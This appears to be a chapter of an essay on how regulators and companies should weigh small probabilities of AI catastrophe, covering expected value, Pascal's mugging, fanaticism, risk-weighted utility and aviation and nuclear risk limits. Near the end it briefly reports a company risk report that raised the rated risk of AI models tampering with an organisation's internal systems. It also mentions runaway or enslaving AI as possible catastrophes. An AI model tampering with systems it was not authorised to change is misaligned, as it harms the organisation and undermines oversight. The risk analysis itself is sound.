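The calculations so far assume that the expected loss, the sum of each loss times its probability, is finite, but it may not be. Suppose the probability is one half for a loss of 1, one quarter for a loss of 2, one eighth for a loss of 4, and so on. Each possible loss adds one half to the sum, so the total grows without limit.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows that something similar can happen under ordinary assumptions. If we know the average and spread of a bell curve, extreme outcomes are so rare that we can ignore them. But we usually have to estimate the spread from limited data and allow for the possibility that it is larger than it looks. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the harm done by each further loss rises much faster than that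 as people approach having nothing. Averaged over all outcomes, the value today of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, which means that people would give up nearly everything they have for a little insurance. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem.

A worst possible loss makes the answer finite again, but Weitzman replies that the answer then depends on where we put it. He sets it with a number λ, the value of avoiding the end of civilisation in multiples of present consumption. For a single human life, λ is about 100. For civilisation it is presumably far higher, but nobody knows by how much. In his numerical example, which uses a standard degree of risk aversion, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of the catastrophe works out as

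qλ/(1 + qλ)

| Probability of catastrophe | Share worth giving up, λ = 100 | Share worth giving up, λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 50% | 91% |
| One in two hundred | 33% | 83% |
| One in a thousand | 9% | 50% |

The value we guess for λ therefore matters as much as the probability. Weitzman wrote about the climate, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen other dangers that might be comparable.

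William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that having nothing is infinitely bad. In that case, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in 10²⁰, which no real society would do. Another is that the tail is extremely heavy. Nordhaus examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that large falls become rare too quickly for the theorem to apply, unless people are far more averse to risk than they normally appear. He also points out that an infinite expected loss cannot guide policy if no available policy would prevent the worst outcomes.

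Nordhaus's data are weak evidence about AI, because wars and recessions in single countries are a poor guide to a disaster that could kill everyone. He concludes only that nobody has yet found a case where the theorem clearly holds, and he includes "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that deserve attention. The philosopher Corey Dethier argues that the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in government decisions.

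Nordhaus suggests a practical test, which is to include rarer and rarer disasters and see whether the answer settles down. The panel's forecasts allow a crude version. Suppose the probability that AI kills at least x people by 2050 is proportional to x^(−a). A curve through 62% at 50 deaths and 1% at 820 million has

a = ln(62)/ln(820 million/50) ≈ 0.25

Without an upper limit on deaths, the expected number is finite only if a is greater than 1, and this tail is heavy enough to make it infinite. But AI can't kill more than 8.2 billion people. With that limit, the expected number is about 62 million, and disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity account for over nine tenths of it. The curve probably overstates the expected deaths, because some of the 62% is for events that kill nobody, and because it implies that more than half of the largest disasters end in extinction, compared with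 about a quarter in the 2022 tournament. Even so, a regulator who ignores every disaster less likely than one in a hundred would miss most of the expected deaths.

### Harms without a price

Some harms don't fit on this scale. If someone uses AI to make sexual images of a woman without her consent, he violates her rights, and the wrong doesn't become acceptable because many other people enjoy the same software. A cost-benefit analysis can include what victims would pay to prevent such images, but a large enough benefit could then outweigh that amount. In guidance on the value of a statistical life, the US Department of Homeland Security (2024) tells its analysts to consider values they can't quantify, including "equity, human dignity, fairness, and distributive impacts".

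A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. A fraud that takes $500 from each of 1,000 people counts the same whether they are rich or poor. One remedy is to give more weight to poorer people's losses. If the weight is inversely proportional to income, $500 counts ten times as much for someone who earns $20,000 a year as for someone who earns $200,000. The Biden administration added such weights to Circular A-4, the handbook for cost-benefit analysis in US agencies. The Trump administration revoked the new version after it had been in place for little more than two months, according to *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (Viscusi, 2025).

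The people who gain from AI may also differ from those who take the risk. Jones notes that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble on rapid growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them. There may be no single level of risk that suits both. He also concedes that his model treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, although many people think extinction is worse.

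Damage to institutions is even harder to quantify. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian by the Economist Intelligence Unit's classification. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040. Such a change might kill nobody and leave economic output unharmed, so it could add nothing to expected deaths or financial losses. But it could make every other AI risk harder to control, because people use courts, elections and a free press to discover mistakes and force governments to correct them.

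Economists can extend the method by asking what people would pay to protect a principle. The US Justice Department has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. But such surveys can't measure what a democracy is worth to people who would no longer be free to answer them. A regulator can instead ask how large the unpriced harm would have to be to change the decision. For the company with the new model, publishing had an expected value of +4.9 units at a one-in-a-hundred risk of the smaller catastrophe, so unpriced harm worth more than 4.9 units would reverse the decision.

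## Whether rare disasters deserve more or less weight than expected value gives them

Even when every harm is measured on one scale, philosophers disagree about how much weight a rare disaster deserves. Some think that multiplying its harm by its probability gives it too much weight, and others think this gives it too little.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case for less weight is a dialogue by Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return he promises to come back the next day and use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶), and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. His expected gain is

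10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days

so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had given a lower probability, the mugger could simply have promised more.

Pascal gave a better answer earlier in the conversation, when the mugger offered to repay 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. He replied that so large a repayment was much less likely than a small one. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promised amount grows, a bigger promise doesn't raise the expected value of handing over the wallet. Pascal loses because he later assigns the same probability to every promise, however large.

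Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare reasoning about AI extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice. If extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever live, preventing it would always be everyone's top priority. Even if only people alive today count, they warn, a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify vastly more public spending and perhaps a halt to AI development.

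In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour bases a version of Pascal's mugging on research on existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will keep a vaccine factory running and save humanity from a plague. The descendant puts the probability of the plague at one in a billion and, if it is real, the chance that the pint saves humanity at one in a million, which gives a combined probability of one in a quadrillion. But if ten quadrillion people could live in the future, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Even if humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later, the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation.

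The descendant also has a problem with ordinary acts, because any of them might affect humanity's survival. Driving to one shop instead of another could cause a collision with a diplomat who is about to conclude a peace treaty. The usual answer is that equally far-fetched dangers of driving to the other shop cancel this one out. Balfour's mugger replies that they would have to cancel exactly, because with so many lives at stake, even the slightest difference in probability would decide which shop to choose.

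A 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity is 100 trillion times as large as the probability that Pascal gave the mugger. The case for taking it seriously also doesn't depend on counting future people, since the expected toll is 8.2 million deaths among people alive today. By contrast, a measure that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves, in expectation, less than a hundredth of a life among people alive today, but 10,000 lives if ten quadrillion future people count. Anyone who suspects that an argument is Pascalian can check whether its conclusion still holds without future people. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger objection, that nobody has good grounds for the 1%, but it applies to the estimate rather than to multiplying by it.

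### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show what it would involve to reject any theory that tells Pascal to hand over his wallet for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999 and otherwise nothing. Then he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times as large and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%.

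| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | One in two |
| About 4,600 | 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ | One in a hundred |
| About 6,900 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ | One in a thousand |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than one in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but a person who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory ranks an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough prize above any sure good, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid theory sometimes ranks a gamble above one with a slightly lower chance of winning, no matter how much larger the second prize is. A non-transitive theory ranks each ticket above the one before it but does not rank the last above the first.

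Timidity is harder to defend when people choose for others than when they choose for themselves. People choosing for themselves might reasonably not care about living 10⁷⁰⁰ years. In *Summary*, Francis changes the example so that each new ticket saves ten times as many lives as the one before. Refusing a ticket then means letting a vast number of people die to avoid a 0.1% drop in the chance of success.

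AI risk concerns losses, and fanaticism about losses starts from common sense. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) imagines Kayla, who has a cough that is probably an allergy but might be COVID-19. She misses her mother's birthday party to protect her grandfather. This is probably the right choice, even though her sacrifice will almost certainly make no difference. Negative fanaticism extends her reasoning to every probability above zero, holding that some possible disaster is always bad enough to justify the sacrifice. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses especially implausible, because a year of suffering is no less bad when many others have come before it.

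Timid theories also make choices depend on events that the chooser can't affect. Suppose option A saves n lives with probability p + q, and option B saves n + N lives with the slightly lower probability p. In some cases, a timid theory doesn't rank B above A, even if N is a trillion times n and p is a trillion times q. Now suppose that n of the lives are in a distant galaxy, where someone else will save them with probability p whatever the chooser does. Choosing A then adds only a probability q of saving those n lives, while choosing B adds a much larger probability p of saving N others. The timid theory still doesn't rank B above A, although B is obviously better.

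### Accepting fanaticism, or doing without a theory

Because of problems like these, Wilkinson (2022) accepts the fanatical conclusion in *In defence of fanaticism*. He compares giving $2,000 for bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, with giving it to a project that has a tiny chance of making an enormous number of blissful lives possible. He favours the project if that number is large enough.

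One of Wilkinson's arguments concerns the ancient Indus Valley, where historians know little about how well people lived. If fanaticism is false, there is a risky option that isn't better than some safe one when considered alone, but becomes better once we add the uncertain value of those ancient lives to both. Yet if archaeologists discovered how the lives had gone, the risky option would no longer be better, whatever they had found. We would therefore have to judge the risky option better now, while knowing that we would reject that judgment once we learned the facts. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

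Russell replies that the principles behind such arguments also cause trouble for fanaticism. One of these principles is that events in places a choice doesn't affect never matter to that choice. In his lottery W, somebody flips a coin until it lands heads and creates 2 happy lives if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Lottery X adds a bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates one life, and if it lands tails, X creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. X therefore creates 1, 3, 7 and so on lives with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. That is always one life fewer than W at the same probability, so W is better. Lottery Y is X with the faces of the bonus coin swapped, and W is better than Y for the same reason.

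If distant events never matter, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create 1 + 2W − 1 = 2W lives, the same number as the two copies of W. So the principle can't hold for every gamble. Russell finds that restricting it to gambles with finitely many outcomes makes it consistent and that this version still supports fanaticism, but he sees no obvious reason to believe only the restricted version. He ends undecided about whether fanaticism is true.

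Other philosophers look for a middle position. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that a rational person may take a range of attitudes to extreme risks, short of the most thorough forms of fanaticism or its opposite. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that the most serious problems for moderate views are also problems for fanaticism.

Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He regards decision theory as a model that, like physical theories, fails outside its range. He thinks people may ignore its advice below some vaguely defined level of improbability. In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Richard Chappell objects that any complete set of choices, formal or not, is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Schwitzgebel replies that people can reasonably decline to commit in advance to an answer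 to the devil. That reply is enough for a private person, who will never have to give the devil an answer. A regulator does have to commit to rules in advance, but the probabilities those rules cover may well be within the range where decision theory works.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* and Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* have revived the idea. Monton argues that people who always maximise expected utility will sometimes ruin themselves needlessly, so they should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever is at stake.

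Any exact cutoff for ignoring small probabilities looks arbitrary. If the cutoff is one in 100,000, a probability of 0.000009 gets no weight, while a probability of 0.000011 can still outweigh any sure good if the prize is large enough. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who use a cutoff become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one when both fall below it.

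Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff can also mean ignoring a large risk that has been divided into small parts. A 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years is about one in 365,000 per day, so a government that applied a cutoff of one in 100,000 to each day would ignore the whole decade's risk. An analyst would make the same mistake by splitting the risk into 1,000 detailed scenarios, each with a probability of one in 100,000, and applying a cutoff of one in 10,000 to each. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes grouping similar outcomes until each group is probable enough to count. Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful method called tail discounting, which ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. The 1,000 scenarios then count together, because the chance of an outcome at least that bad is 1%.

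But someone still has to choose the period over which to measure the probability. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was one in a million by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. A cutoff of one in 100,000 would exclude the risk by 2030 but include the risk by 2100, although the same people gave both estimates.

Another problem is the money pump, a series of choices that each look attractive but together lead to a sure loss. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, finds that one money pump is a difficult challenge for people who discount small probabilities.

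### One in a hundred and one in a thousand are not tiny

This debate hardly matters for the main AI estimates, because they are well above the probabilities below which philosophers have suggested ignoring a risk. Their example cutoffs range from about one in 10,000 down to Schwitzgebel's one in 10³⁰. An estimate of one in a thousand is ten times the highest cutoff, and one in a hundred is a hundred times as high. Even the expert panel's lowest median, 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow, is eight times the highest cutoff. A critic who wants to dismiss these risks as negligible needs a much lower estimate.

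Ordinary precautions also show that people don't treat such probabilities as zero. US law requires homeowners with federally backed mortgages to buy flood insurance if they live where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. A 1% annual chance amounts to a 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage. Many thirty-year-olds with children buy life insurance, though a healthy person of that age has roughly a one in a thousand chance of dying within a year. Nearly every state requires adults to wear seat belts, though an American's risk of dying in a car accident is also about one in a thousand over ten years.

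Insurance is an imperfect comparison for catastrophic AI risk. An insurer can pay for a flooded house with the premiums of people whose houses stayed dry, but nobody could pay compensation after a disaster that killed everyone. Seat belts are a closer parallel because they prevent harm. But they are cheap, so the fact that people wear them doesn't show that an expensive precaution against a risk of the same size is worthwhile.

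### The chance that one action makes the difference

The probability that a particular action prevents a disaster can be far smaller than the probability of the disaster itself. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% probability, and a safety measure would stop one in 10,000 such catastrophes. The measure then has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. If 820 million lives are at stake, it still saves 820 lives in expectation.

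A critic may call the argument for such a measure a Pascal's mugging, because the measure will almost certainly achieve nothing. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that working on such causes is not fundamentally different from voting in an election. One vote is very unlikely to decide the result, but that alone doesn't make voting foolish. The comparison works only if there is evidence that the action makes catastrophe less likely. Voters know which candidate their votes help, but a safety project may have no effect or make matters worse.

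Ignoring small changes in probability can also do great harm when it happens across many decisions. Suppose a company considers 1,000 new features for its products. Each is worth 0.1 units and adds one in 100,000 to the probability of a catastrophe that does 25,000 units of harm. The expected loss from each feature is 0.25 units, more than the gain. If the company rounds one in 100,000 down to zero, it will add them all. It gains 100 units but raises the probability of catastrophe by about one percentage point, for an expected loss of about 250 units.

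Tail discounting avoids this mistake if the catastrophe's probability is already above the cutoff, because it then counts any change in that probability in full, as expected value does. But for the same reason, it doesn't block arguments for costly measures that have only tiny effects on extinction risk, which many people wanted it to do.

Expected value usually needs no such protection when the stakes are finite. If publishing a model adds only one in a million to the probability of the 25,000-unit catastrophe, the expected loss is 0.025 units, against a gain of 10 units. The company can include the risk in its calculation and still publish.

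### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

One argument for expected value is that it works out best in the long run. Kosonen explains that over many trials the average result is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value. Suppose 1,000 companies make independent decisions like the one in the running example, each with a 1% chance of losing 500 units and a 99% chance of gaining 10. Together they can expect to gain 4,900 units, and their chance of losing overall is about one in 300.

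The case for using expected value is good for fraud and break-ins, where losses are frequent and mostly independent. It is much weaker when one loss could prevent all later gains, or when a single flaw could make many releases fail together. Someone who faces a catastrophe only once may reasonably care about more than the average outcome.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory for such people, which Beckstead and Thomas call the best-defended alternative to expected utility theory. It gives each outcome x a utility u(x), as usual, but then transforms the probabilities with a risk function r:

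REU = Σ [r(P(at least as good as x)) − r(P(better than x))] × u(x)

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. The function r always increases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the term in square brackets is the probability of x, and the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person might use r(p) = p², which turns a 50% chance of doing better into a weight of 25%.

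With only two possible outcomes, the formula becomes simpler:

REU = u(worse) + r(probability of the better) × (u(better) − u(worse))

The company that publishes its model is sure of at least −500 and has a chance of 1 − p of getting 510 units more. With r(p) = p²,

REU(publish) = −500 + (1 − p)² × 510

At a one-in-a-hundred probability of catastrophe, the risk-averse value of publishing is −500 + 0.9801 × 510, or about −0.15. The ordinary expected value was +4.9, so risk aversion changes the company's decision from publishing to withholding. At one in a thousand, the risk-averse value is +8.98, so the company still publishes.

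| Probability of catastrophe if the company publishes | Expected value, loss of 500 | Risk-weighted value, loss of 500 | Expected value, loss of 25,000 | Risk-weighted value, loss of 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | +4.9 | −0.15 | −240.1 | −487.7 |
| One in a thousand | +9.49 | +8.98 | −15.01 | −39.99 |
| Break-even probability | 1.96% | 0.99% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The break-even probability falls by about half in both cases, because (1 − p)² is roughly 1 − 2p when p is small. Squaring therefore has almost the same effect as doubling the probability of the catastrophe. That matters when the estimate is already close to break-even, but it is small compared with the tenfold difference between probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a thousand.

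If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand and the loss is 500, reversing the decision would require r(p) = p²⁰. Someone who weighed risks this way would prefer a sure gain of one unit to a 50% chance of gaining a million. They could instead choose a function that falls steeply only for small chances of disaster, but they would need to justify that shape.

### Objections to the extra weight

The most practical worry is counting risk aversion twice. Ordinary expected utility theory explains risk aversion by assuming that each further gain adds less utility than the one before, and each further loss subtracts more. If the company arrived at −500 by asking how terrible the catastrophe would be, that number may already include the company's aversion to large losses. Before applying Buchak's function, it therefore makes sense to check that the utilities measure only how bad the outcomes are.

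A deeper objection is that risk-weighted choices can be inconsistent over time. Suppose the company will toss a coin before it acts. If the coin lands heads, the company gets +10 whatever it planned, and if it lands tails, its plan takes effect. Planning to publish gives the company a 99.5% overall chance of +10, so the plan's risk-weighted value is −500 + 0.995² × 510, or about +4.91. Planning to withhold gives it an equal chance of +10 or 0, which is worth 0.5² × 10 = +2.5. The company therefore plans to publish. But if the coin lands tails, publishing is then worth −0.15 and withholding 0, so the company changes its mind, although it has learned nothing new about the model.

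Someone could exploit this by charging the company a small fee to adopt the plan to publish and another to abandon it. The company can protect itself by sticking to its original plan, but then it has to do something it now thinks is worse. With ordinary expected value, publishing is better both before and after the toss. Defenders of Buchak's theory can reply that the company cares about its whole range of possible results, and that the toss has changed that range.

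The theory also doesn't solve the problem of fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance p of a prize with utility u is worth r(p) × u, which can still be arbitrarily large if utility has no limit. With r(p) = p², Pascal's mugger would have to promise more than 10³² happy days instead of more than 10¹⁶. But the same function doubles the weight of a small chance of the worst outcome, which makes threats more persuasive. Arguments about AI catastrophe are closer to threats than to offers of a prize.

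Extra weight on the worst outcome doesn't always favour caution either, so a risk-averse company needs to consider the disasters that could follow from withholding the model as well as from publishing it. Suppose withholding also carries a 0.5% chance of the 500-unit catastrophe, because defenders will lack a tool they need. With r(p) = p², withholding is then worth −500 + 0.995² × 500, or about −4.99, and publishing is better again at −0.15.

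### May a government be more cautious than its citizens?

Suppose every citizen uses ordinary expected value and judges publication worthwhile despite the 1% chance of catastrophe. A government that applies r(p) = p² and forbids publication makes each of them worse off by their own standards. This is a serious objection to official caution, at least if the citizens are well informed and nobody else is affected.

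For many ordinary harms, a government has less reason for extra caution than an individual does. If a million people each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1,000 to fraud, the total loss will almost certainly be within 3% of $10 million, so the government can plan for it and compensate the victims. It can't do that for a catastrophe that strikes everyone at once.

Catastrophes affect people who have no say, such as children, foreigners and future generations. Citizens also differ in how much risk they will accept, but a published AI model exposes all of them to the same risk. A trustee who doesn't know how much risk a client would accept usually invests cautiously, and a government can justify caution the same way. The analogy is imperfect, because restrictions also burden people who would have accepted the risk.

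A government that decides to give rare disasters extra weight should say so. Doubling the weight of a 1% risk leads to almost the same decision as raising the estimate to 2%, but officials who raise the estimate present a value judgement as a fact about AI. Unless the government states the estimate and the weight separately, forecasters can't correct the first and voters can't reject the second.

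## Setting a limit on acceptable probability

A company that weighs risk against benefit for each new model has a strong incentive to conclude that it can release it. It has already paid for the model, and a small change to the estimated probability of harm can reverse the conclusion. The alternative is to decide in advance how much risk is too much and hold every model to that limit. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set such limits for decades.

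### Aircraft and reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a failure in an aircraft's systems to be more probable if it would do less harm. The table shows the approximate limits in the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Each limit applies to one kind of failure.

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|
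| Discomfort for passengers | One in 1,000 |
| Distress and possibly injuries | One in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injury to a few people | One in 10 million |
| Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | One in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit dates from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours, and that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight-hours. Checking every possible failure against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and allotted each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight-hours. If all 100 were at the limit, a passenger who flew 100 hours a year would have a one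 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year.

For approval, the FAA requires a low calculated probability and also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. It does not accept the calculation alone if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits the risk to each person. Under its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a member of the public's annual risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these limits, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that this usually means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

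Suppose that 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a one in 100,000 yearly risk of dying because of it. A filter that halves the risk would prevent 0.05 expected deaths a year. At the US value of $14.2 million per statistical life, that is worth $710,000 a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a filter that cost $1 million a year, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to install it. Critics say that the test leads to excessive caution and discourages innovation. They also call it vague, and the word "grossly" does leave a lot to the regulator's judgement.

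### Why limits tighten as the death toll grows

A larger possible loss calls for a lower limit on its probability, even without any special aversion to disasters. Suppose the company with the new model may publish whenever the probability of catastrophe is below 0.1%. This rule forbids publication when there is a 0.5% chance of losing 500 units, although publishing has an expected value of +7.45. It also allows publication when there is a 0.08% chance of losing 25,000 units, although the expected value is about −10. Avoiding both kinds of mistake requires a limit about fifty times lower for the larger loss.

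A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between a one-in-a-million chance that one resident dies and a one-in-a-million chance that a whole city dies together. ONR has a separate limit for accidents that would kill 100 or more people, because these could have regional or national consequences. The total risk of such accidents at a site is unacceptable above one in 100,000 a year, and inspectors stop seeking improvements below one in 10 million.

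Regulators agree much less about large accidents than about individual risk. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. But Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An older guide to nuclear risk, published by ONR, warns that the same limits may not suit every industry, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

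Whether AI risk counts as tolerable can depend on whether the limit is individual or societal. The LEAP panel's medians imply a yearly risk of about 0.02% that AI kills a tenth of humanity if progress is slow, and 0.2% if it is rapid. One person's risk of dying this way is a tenth of that, or one in 50,000 a year with slow progress and one in 5,000 with rapid progress. By the British standard for individuals, the slow-progress risk is tolerable if it is ALARP and the rapid-progress risk is unacceptable. But even with slow progress, the yearly risk of the catastrophe itself is one in 5,000, twenty times the level that ONR considers unacceptable for an accident with 100 deaths. The Delphi study's estimates of 10% or more exceed such limits by even more, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out.

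The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because ONR's limit is for one site and the panel's forecast covers all AI worldwide. AI may also bring much larger benefits than a power station. But 820 million deaths is 8.2 million times as many as 100. A limit tightened in proportion would be about one in 820 billion a year, and nobody could show that an AI model met it.

### From a risk limit to a capability limit

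Koessler and colleagues propose a way around this difficulty. A company would first choose a risk threshold, then work out which model abilities would push the risk above it, and make those abilities its capability thresholds. It would then mainly test for the abilities, because they are easier to measure than the probability of a disaster.

Suppose a company decides that a model may add at most one in a thousand to the yearly probability of a biological attack with over 1,000 deaths. It estimates that 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success without the model. If the model raised that chance to one in 10,000, it would add

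20 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.0018

or almost twice the limit. The model reaches the limit when it raises each group's chance of success to six in 100,000, so the capability threshold is the level of skill that makes an attacker six times as likely to succeed. Above that level the company needs safeguards. If they stop nine groups in ten from getting any help, the added risk falls from 0.0018 to 0.00018, and the company can proceed. All these numbers are invented, and in practice the number of groups and their chances of success would be very hard to estimate.

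The main advantage of starting with a risk threshold is that it concerns the harm itself. A company that chooses capability thresholds directly may restrict a harmless ability, or accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that an unwelcome estimate is acceptable. Such a limit also makes someone more likely to act on the estimate. A regulator who limits the harm doesn't have to prescribe particular safety measures, which may soon be out of date.

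But the limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. In the example, assuming 10 groups instead of 20 would cut the added risk to 0.0009 and make the safeguards unnecessary. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check such estimates, or that companies ask a different assessor about each step of an attack. One assessor might estimate the chance of acquiring a pathogen and another the chance of releasing it.

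They think the most serious objection is that the estimates are unreliable. Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has countless uses, and its developer can't be responsible for all of them. They reply that a regulator can limit the threshold to direct effects, so that a terrorist's use of the model counts but job losses don't. People will also disagree about the value of a life and how cautious to be, but companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

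Because the estimates are so poor, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. A company that exceeded its limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of cancelling the release. That is reasonable when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but it leaves the company some of the discretion that the limit was supposed to remove.

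### What laws and companies specify

Lawmakers have defined the size of a catastrophe more precisely than its acceptable probability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives exact figures for casualties and damage. It covers only foreseeable and material risks, but does not define those terms numerically.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to set criteria for acceptable risk. These must include a safety margin in case a model's abilities improve after testing or users get around its safeguards. Companies may express their estimates in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", or as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. The code's numerical example uses the letters X and Y in place of figures.

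Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta uses them to decide when to halt a release or further development, while Anthropic and OpenAI use them to decide when particular safety standards apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI that doubles the rate of progress (Anthropic, 2026). Such thresholds are based on what a model could do, but often leave out how likely anyone is to do harm with it.

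A company can promise to limit risk without setting a numerical limit. Anthropic, for example, committed in 2023 to keep risks "below acceptable levels", according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy linked capability levels to required safeguards, and that the company committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), also provides for risk reports and external reviews of them.

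Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main conclusions in words. For example, it calls the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends, "low". In the same report, the company raised its rating of the risk that its models tamper with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Readers can see from the new rating that the risk has grown, but unless a company ties such words to numbers, nobody outside it can tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

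Outside reviewers also have less power than an aviation regulator such as the FAA, which sets limits that aircraft manufacturers have to satisfy. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions.

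Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margin and rarely add up a model's different risks. It is also unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model, or whether reducing another risk could make up for it. Some other industries allow such trade-offs, but it is hard to see how less fraud could compensate for a higher chance of a pandemic. Capability thresholds work badly for discrimination and other rights violations, which a test of a model's abilities may not reveal.

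### Small risks over many releases

A limit on the risk from each release does not cap the total risk, which grows with the number of releases. Suppose ten companies each make ten releases, and the risks are independent. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then about 9.5% if each release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing one, and about 63% if the chance is one in 100. To keep the total at 1%, the risk from each release would have to stay below about one in 10,000.

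The calculation assumes the releases are independent. If all 100 models had the same hidden flaw and either all caused a catastrophe or none did, the total risk would be no higher than that of a single release. Shared flaws therefore reduce the chance of at least one catastrophe, but they make several catastrophes at once more likely.

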